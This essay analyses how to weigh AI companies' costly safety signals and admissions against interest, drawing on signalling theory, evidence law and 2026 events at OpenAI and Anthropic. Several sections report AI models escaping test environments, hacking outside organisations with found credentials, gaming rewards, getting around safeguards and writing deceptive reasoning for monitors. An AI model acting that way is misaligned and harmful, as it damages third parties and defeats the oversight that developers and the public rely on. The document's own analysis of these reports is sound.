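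Quek also tested how people respond to each kind of cost. He asked 1,707 American adults to read about a country that threatens war over a piece of territory. They were told that the threat had cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry it out. With sunk costs, the average rating was 3.42 at a cost of 0, 2.99 at 2 and 4.27 at 10. Small costs didn't improve credibility for tied hands or installments either. Only reducible costs improved it at both levels, raising the average rating from 3.11 to 4.04 at a cost of 2 and 4.95 at a cost of 10.

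These results measure what convinces people, which may differ from what should. In the sunk-cost experiment, more than half of the people who read about a free threat still found it credible. But the low ratings for low-cost signals make sense because, as Fearon had suggested, someone who could have spent a lot and chose to spend a little may be revealing a lack of commitment. An AI company that publicizes a small safety grant or a two-day delay has given readers little reason to think it would accept a large loss.

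### OpenAI's pauses and its shelved model

OpenAI's delays in 2026 are harder to dismiss as small. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the models were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity exam.

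The company gave its response on August 18 in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to research. It also estimated that its expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models being monitored. (This is a different figure from the 20% of its computing power that OpenAI promised to alignment research in 2023.)

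The lost weeks are a sunk cost, and the monitoring is an installment cost that OpenAI can stop incurring. Neither is very good evidence of sincerity, because even a company that didn't care about alignment would want to fix a system that had just attacked five other organizations. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework, which was another strong reason to pause. If a company worried about alignment had a 95% chance of pausing in these circumstances, and an unworried one had a 75% chance, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.3.

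The next pause followed a similar pattern. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that in September, an agent OpenAI was training in a supposedly offline environment reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models and restarted on October 1 without internet access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. By then OpenAI was also under political pressure, as Senator Chris Van Hollen had already said it should withdraw GPT-6 Astra from public use if it couldn't guarantee the model's safety.

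Two other decisions are better evidence, because outsiders knew less about the problems behind them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff using a new model internally saw kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and later disclosed the failures. It gave up relatively little by doing so, since the model was only in limited internal use.

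Holding back a finished product probably cost more. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because meeting its safety standards would take more time. If OpenAI had released the model, customers might not have learned for months how it had done in internal tests. The decision still doesn't prove unusual concern, because a model that fails safety tests may also embarrass its maker or annoy customers. The loss was also temporary, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

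### Anthropic's pledge to halt

In September 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework of its kind, which matched levels of AI capability with the safeguards each would require. The company voluntarily committed to pause development and deployment if its models reached the next level before the safeguards were ready.

A company gives up nothing on the day it makes a promise like this. The promise is informative only if breaking it would hurt the company, and Anthropic had limited that harm. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe an escape clause in a footnote. It originally covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities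 without equivalent protections, which could easily happen in a close race. An insincere company could therefore have made the same pledge without risking much, although many people took it to be binding.

Anthropic removed the pledge on February 24, 2026. The new version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one company paused to work on safety while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the paused company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals it called "not hard commitments." According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote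 that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast."

A costly signal has to give up that flexibility, because a company shows little by making a commitment it can drop whenever it is tempted to. But Anthropic's argument has some merit. Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company wouldn't keep. They also note that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. So a costly commitment can make a company's other statements less reliable.

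The change lowers the value of similar promises, though it doesn't prove that Anthropic was insincere in 2023. Readers now know that a leading developer can remove its main commitment before having to honor it. Williams and Freund argue that the industry also lost a possible credible signal, because an actual pause would have shown that Anthropic thought the risks were serious, though they had never thought a pause likely.

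Anthropic may also have doubted that its safeguards would be ready in time, since a company that was sure of this would have little reason to drop a promise to wait for them. In the revised policy, the company wrote that it expected to lead the industry in reducing risks from AI that can automate the work of top research teams, but could not guarantee safety on its own.

### The dispute over Anthropic's record

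In September 2026, after several AI researchers had publicly resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that he also offered outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems. The next month, Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, published a list of nine things the company had done that seemed hard to reconcile with this caution. Mowshowitz (2026) presents Calvin's list and Amodei's answer in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, an issue of his AI newsletter.

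Four of Calvin's items were about speed. Anthropic had started a team to design its own chips, signed deals for $500 billion of computing power, let Claude lead 26% of its AI development tasks, and spent heavily on using AI to speed up AI research. Two other items were about Anthropic's rules. It had removed the halt pledge, and its separate compliance framework, which Calvin considered weaker, placed no binding limits on how it used models internally.

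The other three were about what the company told people in power. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration," not as evidence of misaligned goals, but later backed away from that claim. It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place." It also gave Congress a draft bill that would override many state AI laws and, in Calvin's view, make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

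Amodei replied that Anthropic had sacrificed far more for safety over the same year than Calvin's list suggested. He cited the company's support for SB 53, a California law on AI transparency, and its strict filters to stop people using its models to make biological weapons. He said Anthropic had delayed its powerful Mythos model, clashed with the US military, put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, backed export controls and refused to sell to companies based in China. He also listed Anthropic's detailed safety reports and an essay on AI policy.

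He also disputed some of Calvin's items. He said the four about speed were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown, and that the changes to the rules gave the company flexibility it needed. He accepted that it could have handled the last three better. All this followed from a strategy he calls a "race to the top", based on the idea that a responsible company can raise standards across the industry but has far more influence if its own models are among the best.

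Mowshowitz agreed that Amodei's examples had been expensive for Anthropic, and he did not think any of them was a scheme. But he believed that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to act as it did, sometimes in ways the public couldn't see. He concluded that a company can be the best available option and still not be good enough.

Each item on the two lists matters only to the extent that a company without Anthropic's professed concerns would have acted differently, so counting the items won't settle the dispute. The deals for computing power are weak evidence for either side, because an indifferent company would sign them to make money and, by Amodei's own theory, a concerned company would sign them to stay influential. This partly answers Calvin, but it also means that nobody can use Anthropic's rapid growth to check whether Amodei sincerely holds that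 theory.

The letter to Congress is more relevant to Anthropic's stated odds than anything else on either list, because it contained a claim about alignment. Anthropic gave up nothing by attributing the hacking to a bad configuration, and the explanation made the company look better, so it deserved heavy discounting even before Anthropic backed away from it.

### Refunds, reversals and pressure

Amodei correctly pointed out that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for every item on his list, and it would be unfair to treat any possible benefit as proof of bad faith. A reader can instead try to estimate the net cost by subtracting what the company got back. In the earlier example, a delay cost an insincere company 140 and being believed was worth 100. If the delay also brings 50 worth of publicity, the net cost falls to 90, which is less than the value of being believed, so an insincere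 company would benefit from delaying.

To find refunds, the reader can ask:

- Did the act advertise the product?
- Did it help the company hire or keep staff?
- Would the rules it supports hurt its rivals more than itself?
- Would it keep these benefits if it later abandoned the safety work?

How a company recovers the money it spends on a signal matters, because some ways of recovering it make the signal stronger. A company that invests in interpretable models, and can recover the money only by using them, has a reason to follow through. Publicity gives it no such reason, because the company benefits immediately and keeps the benefit whatever it does next.

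Anthropic's handling of Mythos shows how hard it can be to tell a sacrifice from advertising. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 the company published a 244-page report on Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public because of its hacking abilities. It offered the model to selected technology partners so that they could strengthen their defenses, which gave them a real head start. Anthropic gave up revenue from everyone else, but announcing that a product is too powerful to sell can also be very effective advertising.

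The effect on hiring is harder to price. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic is under strong pressure to appear to share its employees' safety-minded values because it wants to keep those employees. If so, a costly safety measure may be worth its cost to Anthropic because it prevents resignations. But the argument also counts against the critics, because employees who would leave over a broken promise give Anthropic more reason to keep it, which makes the promise more believable.

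David Sacks, then an AI adviser to President Trump, also accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture," meaning that it wanted regulation that would protect it from smaller competitors. The charge stemmed partly from Anthropic's support for SB 53, which no other major AI company openly backed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy*. But the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the charge. Amodei wrote in an August 2026 post, preserved by The Code, that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow the leading companies and favor smaller ones. Export controls are a more doubtful case, because Anthropic loses Chinese customers but the controls also hold back its Chinese rivals.

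Other questions are how quickly the company could undo the act, who could stop it, and how much of the cost it would get back. OpenAI can't recover two weeks of lost training, but it could loosen its monitoring next month. A company can usually rewrite a safety framework by publishing a new version. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a review on the forum LessWrong, called the latest version of Anthropic's framework "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." Giving shares to an independent fund is harder to reverse, although it may have little to do with alignment.

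Even an irreversible sacrifice may be a poor guide to what a company will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure rivals that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It identifies two difficulties that also apply to companies. First, power may grow so much that today's sacrifices look trivial, so an aggressive actor could behave well until it gains a decisive advantage. Second, intentions can change, because new people take charge or the same people change their minds. A company might sincerely give up $1 billion in sales this year and still refuse to give up $1 trillion later.

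The reader should also ask whether the company had a choice, or whether a law, a court order or an accident would have made almost any company do the same. It also matters whether the company made its decision before or after the pressure began. When the US government ordered the suspension of all access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the harm to the company was not evidence of its values.

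Anthropic's clash with the military is a less clear case. The Department of Defense designated the company a supply chain risk, in a dispute that raised the question of whether the military should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* explains that a judge temporarily blocked the designation in March 2026. The government imposed the penalty, but if Anthropic could have avoided it by agreeing to the military's terms, the company chose to accept it. That would be good evidence that Anthropic will lose money over a principle, but the principle is about how people should use AI, not whether anyone can align it.

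### Why concern is not confidence

This last problem affects nearly every act in both companies' records. Paying for safety is evidence that a company is worried, and a worried company may think its chances of solving alignment are poor. Suppose a reader sorts companies into three groups and estimates how likely each would be to pause training without being forced to:

| Kind of company | Reader's estimate before the pause | Chance that it would pause | Reader's estimate after the pause |
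|---|---|---|---|
| Unconcerned | 50% | 20% | 25% |
| Concerned and hopeful about alignment | 30% | 50% | 37.5% |
| Concerned and pessimistic about alignment | 20% | 75% | 37.5% |

The pause raises the probability that the company is concerned from 50% to 75%, but it nearly doubles the probability that the company is pessimistic. Before the pause, a concerned company was more likely to be hopeful than pessimistic, and afterwards it is equally likely to be either. If the same company had just announced that it would probably solve alignment, the pause would be a reason to trust its motives but doubt its forecast.

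In its November post, OpenAI wrote that it relies heavily on containment during research because "we cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm." Its spending on offline training and monitoring is therefore partly a substitute for alignment, since a company that trusted its models completely would have much less reason to contain them.

Safety spending may well improve a company's real odds, and a careful company should do better than a careless one facing the same problem. How much better depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great to someone who believes that alignment is difficult but within reach of the company's methods. If the problem goes well beyond those methods, he thinks things look grim for everyone. Readers can't infer from a company's sacrifices how hard the problem is.

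Some acts are evidence about alignment itself, because they are riskier for an organization whose alignment work is going badly. The best current example may be Anthropic's announcement in 2026 that it was giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, access similar to an employee's. Such access is a much greater risk for a company hiding bad results than for one whose models behave as it says they do, for which it is a minor inconvenience, so it comes close to meeting Spence's condition. The value of the signal depends on whether the evaluators can look where they like and publish what they find, and even then they can examine only existing models.

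## Asking whether the statement runs against the speaker's interest

A chief executive who tells investors that a product doesn't work spends nothing to say so, but may lose a great deal if they believe it. People seldom make such an admission against interest unless they think it is true, so it needs less discounting than good news from the same person.

### What a biased speaker's bad news is worth

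In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert modeled a decision maker who has to rely on imperfect advice, and found that biased advisers can be useful. Myers (1998) applied the model to foreign policy in *When biased advice is a good thing*, arguing that when a biased adviser unexpectedly recommends against a policy, a leader learns something about its dangers that a neutral adviser could not convey.

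Suppose a reader gives an alignment program a 50% chance of working, and can ask either a neutral reviewer or the program's director whether it will. The reviewer is right 70% of the time. The director usually praises the program, even when it will fail.

| Adviser | Chance of praise if the program will work | Chance of praise if it will fail | Reader's estimate after praise | Reader's estimate after criticism |
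|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral reviewer | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| Program director | 95% | 70% | 58% | 14% |

Praise from the director raises the reader's estimate by only 8 points, but criticism lowers it by 36, which is more than the reviewer's criticism would. However, the director criticizes the program less than one time in five, so a reader who waits for an admission usually won't get one. The calculation also depends on knowing which way the director is biased, since a director who wanted an excuse to close the program would have a reason to criticize it.

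Stock ratings provide some evidence that speakers' interests affect what they say. Analysts' employers often want business from the companies being rated, which discourages harsh ratings. CFA Institute's *Can Investors Profit from the Prophets?* (2001) describes about 360,000 recommendations by more than 4,300 analysts, on a scale from 1 (strong buy) to 5 (strong sell). The average was already on the "buy" side of the midpoint in 1986, at 2.37, and had moved further that way by 1996, to 2.04.

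Womack (1996), in *Do Brokerage Analysts' Recommendations Have Investment Value?*, measured how share prices moved after analysts at major US brokerages changed their advice. Prices moved immediately, then kept drifting in the same direction. The further rise after new "buy" recommendations averaged 2.4% and soon ended, while the further fall after new "sell" recommendations averaged 9.1% and lasted six months. Investors had at first underestimated both kinds of advice, but the "sell" advice by much more. Bias may not fully explain the difference, because betting against a stock is harder than buying one, which could slow a fall.

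The evidence from politics is weaker. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, studied a false rumor that President Obama's health care law would make elderly patients discuss euthanasia with officials. In a May 2010 experiment with 1,596 people, some read a news story containing the rumor, and others read the rumor with a correction from medical and retirement associations. Two more groups also saw a politician debunk it, a Democrat in one group and a Republican in the other. A control group read no story.

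In the control group, 50% of people rejected the rumor, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's correction. But across the whole sample, the three corrections worked about equally well. The Republican's correction did best among people who passed two attention checks, although even there its lead over the Democrat's could have been chance. A week later, the effect of every correction had faded.

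Berinsky chose Republican Senator John Isakson as an unlikely source because Isakson was defending part of a Democratic president's law. But Isakson had helped draft the provisions behind the rumor, so he was defending his own work as well as speaking against his party's interest. A reader who considered only one of those interests would misjudge how surprising his statement was.

### How courts handle admissions

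Courts usually exclude hearsay, such as a witness's account of what somebody else said outside court, because nobody can cross-examine the original speaker. US Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against the speaker's interest. The committee behind the rule reasoned that people don't make damaging statements about themselves "unless satisfied for good reasons that they are true," as quoted in a report from New Jersey Courts.

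The exception applies only if the speaker is unavailable to testify, according to the law journal article *Facially Exculpatory Yet Inherently Incriminating* (2019). The *Federal Rules of Evidence* also require that a reasonable person in the speaker's position would have made the statement only if they believed it, because at the time it threatened their money or property, weakened their legal claim against someone else, or exposed them to liability. In a criminal case, a statement that exposes the speaker to prosecution also needs support from the circumstances. Judges must now consider all the circumstances of the statement and any evidence that supports or undermines it, according to the American Association for Justice's *Rule Changes Effective Dec. 1, 2024*.

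The most useful refinement of this test is to examine each remark separately, as the U.S. Supreme Court required courts to do in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris was driving. Harris confessed to transporting it but said it belonged to a man named Williamson, and a trial judge let the jury hear an agent's account of the whole confession. The justices vacated the judgment against Williamson. Harris gave up his only real defense when he admitted that he knew about the cocaine, but he may have helped himself by naming Williamson, because minor players often get shorter sentences.

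Justice O'Connor wrote that "one of the most effective ways to lie is to mix falsehood with truth." A damaging admission doesn't make the remarks around it more credible. Four other justices went further and would have excluded everything Harris said, because he had mixed his admissions so closely with attempts to shift the blame.

A reader can apply the same approach to an AI researcher's post by splitting it into separate remarks, considering the researcher's position at the time, and looking for support elsewhere. Like the legal rule, this mainly tests whether the researcher believed each remark, so the reader still has to ask whether the researcher was in a position to know.

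### Listing gains and losses

For each remark, the reader should ask what the speaker would gain and lose if everyone believed it. The answer may differ by audience, so the reader should consider investors, customers, recruits, colleagues, donors and regulators. The reader should then compare these gains and losses with those of saying nothing, since most people who hold an awkward opinion can keep it to themselves.

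The table applies this to four kinds of speaker who might say something alarming about AI.

| Speaker | What they may gain if people believe the alarm | What they may lose | An admission that would count heavily |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company about to sell shares | A reputation for powerful products and for honesty | Investors, customers, freedom from regulation | "Our safety tests are becoming less reliable" |
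| An employee who owns shares | Respect from worried colleagues, more resources for their team | Share value, their managers' goodwill | "My team doesn't know how to solve this" |
| A departing employee | Attention, a principled reason for leaving | References, friendships, the value of any shares they keep | "My old employer takes safety seriously" |
| A nonprofit funded to reduce the danger | Donations, influence over policy | Credibility if the alarm proves false | "Our research failed" or "The danger is smaller than we thought" |

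The same statement can go against one speaker's interest and serve another's. "Alignment is much harder than we thought" could frighten a company's investors, but it could also help a nonprofit raise money. A departing employee's criticism of a former employer is less surprising than praise, although it may still hurt the person's job prospects if they want to stay in the industry.

The list can also contain large unknowns. Outsiders rarely know how many shares an employee owns, whether a resignation followed a quarrel, or what someone plans to do next. If one of these facts could reverse the conclusion, readers should treat the statement as neutral until they know that fact.

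### What Anthropic's staff said in September 2026

Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing to build self-improving superintelligence, and his resignation led several people at the company to speak publicly about the danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Coxon said he was leaving the industry altogether. That removes the possible motive of promoting a rival company that had hired him. He still gained a great deal of attention, and the criticism justified his decision to leave.

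Coxon's concessions therefore deserve more weight than his accusations. According to Stanciuc, Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but not that it was fake. Coxon also wrote that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well, while many at OpenAI had not absorbed them. Someone who only wanted to hurt Anthropic would have left that out. Coxon thought Anthropic's staff carried on because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

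Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day. His post made three points with very different implications for the company. He agreed with Coxon about the danger and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best." CBS News reports that he also wrote that the company did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was "not clearly on track to."

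It is hard to tell whose interest the 10% figure serves, since an investor could take it as a warning or as proof that the technology is powerful. "Trying its best" flatters Hubinger's employer, and the admission that follows doesn't make it more believable. The remark about the plan runs against both Anthropic's interest and his own, because he made it weeks before the company expected to sell shares, and producing such a plan is part of an alignment lead's job.

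The third remark is also the one Hubinger was best placed to make. Nobody has observed how often superintelligence kills its makers, so his 10% is a guess, however sincere. But as head of alignment science, he should know whether Anthropic currently has a plan. The remark doesn't imply that the company will fail, because it could still find one. But it gives readers good reason to stop assuming that Anthropic's hopeful statements rest on an unpublished solution.

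Hubinger may have had something to gain by saying this. Many of his colleagues probably admire candor, and his warning supported a slowdown that Anthropic's leaders, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan, have also backed. But he had held similar views long before the share sale. His 2025 essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, began as a document for colleagues, so it probably wasn't written to influence investors.

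In that essay Hubinger also recalled a presentation from early 2024, where he estimated the chances that three problems with training would turn out to be catastrophic. He gave 5–10% to models becoming misaligned just from learning to predict text, 10–15% to further training bringing out misaligned characters, and 20–25% to training on long real-world tasks producing agents that seek power. By 2025 he had cut the first estimate to 1–5%, because much larger models had not shown the problem. Someone exaggerating the danger for effect would have had little reason to lower an estimate.

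In a follow-up to his September post, Hubinger wrote that the risk from current models was "low." According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Anthropic had said this was happening faster than it expected. Quoting the 10% without this clarification could suggest that he thought the Claude models then on sale might kill everyone.

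The clarification needs more discounting than the admission, because Anthropic sells current models and benefits if customers think they are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) backs the clarification with a detailed argument that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model's behavior is very unlikely. The report also lists weaknesses in that argument, including the possibility that models recognize tests more often than the company believes. According to International Business Times, Anthropic wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. That statement runs against the company's interest, so it is more informative than the claim that the expected harm is low.

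Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on how people can supervise systems smarter than themselves, then added that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps within a few years. He wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Marks still worked at Anthropic, so he had less reason than Coxon to attack it, and his comment supports Coxon's claim that the fear is sincere. But he gave no probability and didn't admit that any method had failed. Senior staff may be more worried because they know worse news than junior staff, or because they joined early when AI already worried them. The second explanation would make their concern sincere without making it better informed.

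Coxon, Hubinger and Marks also shouldn't count as three independent witnesses. They had worked at the same company, where they could have learned from the same results and conversations. Hubinger and Marks were replying to Coxon's post, which was easier than speaking out alone. Anthropic declined to comment on the posts.

### Anonymous doubts

In November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI questioned whether their unreleased models had become too powerful to release. According to Daily Sabah's summary, the report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside the companies. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models.

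The employees were mainly concerned about how models are trained and monitored. Reinforcement learning can teach models to earn rewards by cheating and to get around safeguards, and the most advanced internal systems were reportedly writing deceptive explanations of their reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. A company would gain little from publicizing either problem, because both suggest that its usual ways of training and checking models are failing.

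Anonymity complicates the interest test. An employee who talks secretly to a reporter risks dismissal if caught, but otherwise loses much less than Hubinger could by speaking under his own name, and gets no fame. Readers can't tell whether an anonymous source is an alignment researcher who has seen the deceptive explanations or somebody in another department who has heard about them. Worried employees are more likely to contact a reporter than contented ones, so even two dozen sources can't show how common the doubts are among thousands of staff.

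The companies' replies are more informative than a refusal to comment. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back releases even when doing so is costly. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. In Daily Sabah's account of the replies, neither company disputed that employees had these doubts.

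Anthropic's first point is partly an admission, because the company uses its strongest models internally before it sells them. It is also convenient for a company that wants to release those models, because it makes the alternative look less safe. The second point commits Anthropic to nothing, since "may slow down" is compatible with never slowing down.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic made its most formal statement about these dangers in the prospectus for its share sale, published on October 26, 2026. US law requires companies to describe the main risks to investors. Risks take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, while the quantum computing company Quantinuum's has 50,400 and Meta's had 15,600.

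Shortly before Anthropic's filing, The State of AI, a small news site, argued that the prospectus would be better evidence than anything the company had said before. The site said Anthropic had little to lose by talking about existential risk, because doing so had set it apart from its competitors. Officers and directors sign a prospectus, and investors can sue if the company misleads them.

But that liability pushes companies to disclose too much. Shareholders may sue if a company leaves out a danger that later materializes, while nobody is likely to complain if it lists one that never does. So even a company with an excellent alignment program would warn about misalignment. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share sales, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

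Accounting research supports both views. Campbell and colleagues found in 2014 that US companies facing more of a particular kind of risk devoted more of their annual risk disclosures to it. Hope, Hu and Lu found in 2016 that investors reacted more strongly when companies included more specifics, such as names, places and amounts. But Cazier, McMullin and Treu found in 2021 that courts and regulators were less likely to fault long, standardized risk sections, which gives lawyers a reason to pad them. All three studies looked mainly at established companies rather than prospectuses, and none tested warnings about human extinction.

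This research suggests looking past the length of the section and its most dramatic phrases. Anthropic's warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" made headlines, but the company had been saying similar things for years. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, but no honest company could guarantee that.

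The more useful passages describe something that has already happened or a particular tool that is getting worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and warned that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." A month earlier, Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, quoted a draft in which the company called models' possible awareness of its tests "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety."

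These admissions weaken Anthropic's case that current models pose little risk, which depends partly on tests of how models behave. If models can tell when someone is testing them, a low rate of misbehavior in tests is weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Leike had conceded something similar when he compared the hardest part of alignment to improving a score that nobody can fully trust, but he was writing for other researchers, not prospective investors.

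Anthropic also disclosed that Claude writes a large and growing share of its code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine the work meant to detect misalignment. The company cannot easily dismiss this risk as distant, because it has already confirmed that Claude does some of that work.

Another disclosure should be split, as the Supreme Court recommended, into the parts that hurt the speaker and the parts that help. Anthropic went against its own interest when it told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it had found to gain administrator control, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information, details that also hurt the company. Anthropic added that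 it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This reassurance serves the company's interest, and it resembles the explanation Anthropic gave Congress and later backed away from.

Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely for his newsletter, thought Anthropic wanted to sound as much as possible like a normal company and had downplayed the danger "quite a lot." He noted that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated most alignment problems as routine. Nolan reports that Anthropic acknowledged that the concern exists "within our organization," but that is much milder than what Hubinger had written under his own name.

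If Mowshowitz is right, the section was so long that it hid how mild its message was. A company trying to reassure investors is unlikely to invent problems with its own tests, so readers can then treat the specific problems it admits as a minimum.

### MIRI's verdict on its own research

Nonprofits have different interests. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which began working on alignment years before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, told its supporters in December 2020 that the research program it had pursued since 2017 had largely failed. Its leaders no longer had enough hope in the program to make it their main effort.

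MIRI's admission is about as clear as any alignment organization has made. Donors had paid for the research, and MIRI's reputation depended on its ability to do it. It could have called the results promising and continued, as many research groups do. Its leaders also knew the work better than anyone outside, partly because MIRI had kept much of it private.

The admission is weaker evidence about other people's research than about MIRI's own. A program can fail because the problem is too hard, the approach is wrong, or the team is too small. MIRI's leaders might have been tempted to blame the problem, since it is less embarrassing to fail at an impossible task than at a possible one. Their verdict should lower a reader's estimate of the odds for similar programs more than for the experiments AI companies now run on large models.

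In January 2024 MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and that it would now prioritize persuading governments and the public to stop the development of superintelligence. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's argument. It predicts that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods will cause human extinction, and it calls for an aggressive policy response.

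Pessimism suits this mission better than it suited the old one, because a campaign to halt AI development would lose much of its support if most people came to think that alignment was going well. MIRI's president and its founder also published a bestselling book in 2025 arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2026) marked the book's anniversary by giving away 1,000 electronic copies and appealing for "all hands on deck."

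MIRI's pessimism probably led to its campaign, since MIRI admitted failure more than three years before it adopted the new strategy. But once an organization has built its work around a belief, repeating the belief is no longer an admission. Today it would be surprising for MIRI to say that some alignment method had worked better than it expected. A reader should take such a statement very seriously, and give MIRI's latest warnings about as much weight as the arguments in them deserve.

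### When alarm is good advertising

The interest test assumes that a company suffers when people believe its technology is dangerous. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, questioned this after Hubinger's post, telling the BBC that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing," since Anthropic and OpenAI were both approaching share sales. Public worry can make a product sound powerful, and it can also make a company look like the safest one to buy from.

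Anthropic gave the objection some support when it told investors that it expected the market to reward safe and trustworthy AI. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* describes the combination of enormous risk and potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point.

One version of the objection doesn't accuse anyone of lying. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that the company's employees were worried but accused it of "tractability washing." Shapira argued that presenting alignment as a problem Anthropic is working on makes it seem acceptable to keep building AI. On this view, the message reassures people by suggesting that someone competent has the danger under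 control.

Expressing alarm can also hurt an organization, as Hall's own reaction shows. She was shocked by what Anthropic's staff had written and said she would "plead with investors not to invest" in the company if those were its values. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that President Trump called AI leaders' fears "a hoax," and that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia supplies much of the industry's hardware, called them a "distraction."

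Some of the harm to a company that raises alarm about AI could come from government. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news report, describes Anthropic's warning to investors that its public positions on AI safety might lead to investigations, selective enforcement, lost government contracts and visa problems for its staff. A company might still decide that the publicity was worth these risks. Outsiders can't compare the two accurately enough to say whether raising alarm benefits the company overall.

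Readers can usually judge whether a statement runs against the speaker's interest by asking whether it conveys "our technology is powerful" or "our method is not working." The first message can attract customers and investors even when it sounds frightening. The second is much less likely to attract them, because it suggests that the company can't control what it makes and doesn't know when it will be able to.

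"AI could kill all humans" and warnings that a model is too good at hacking to release mostly convey the first message. Hubinger's remark about the missing plan conveys the second, as do Anthropic's admission that its alignment measurements may get worse and the anonymous reports of deceptive explanations.

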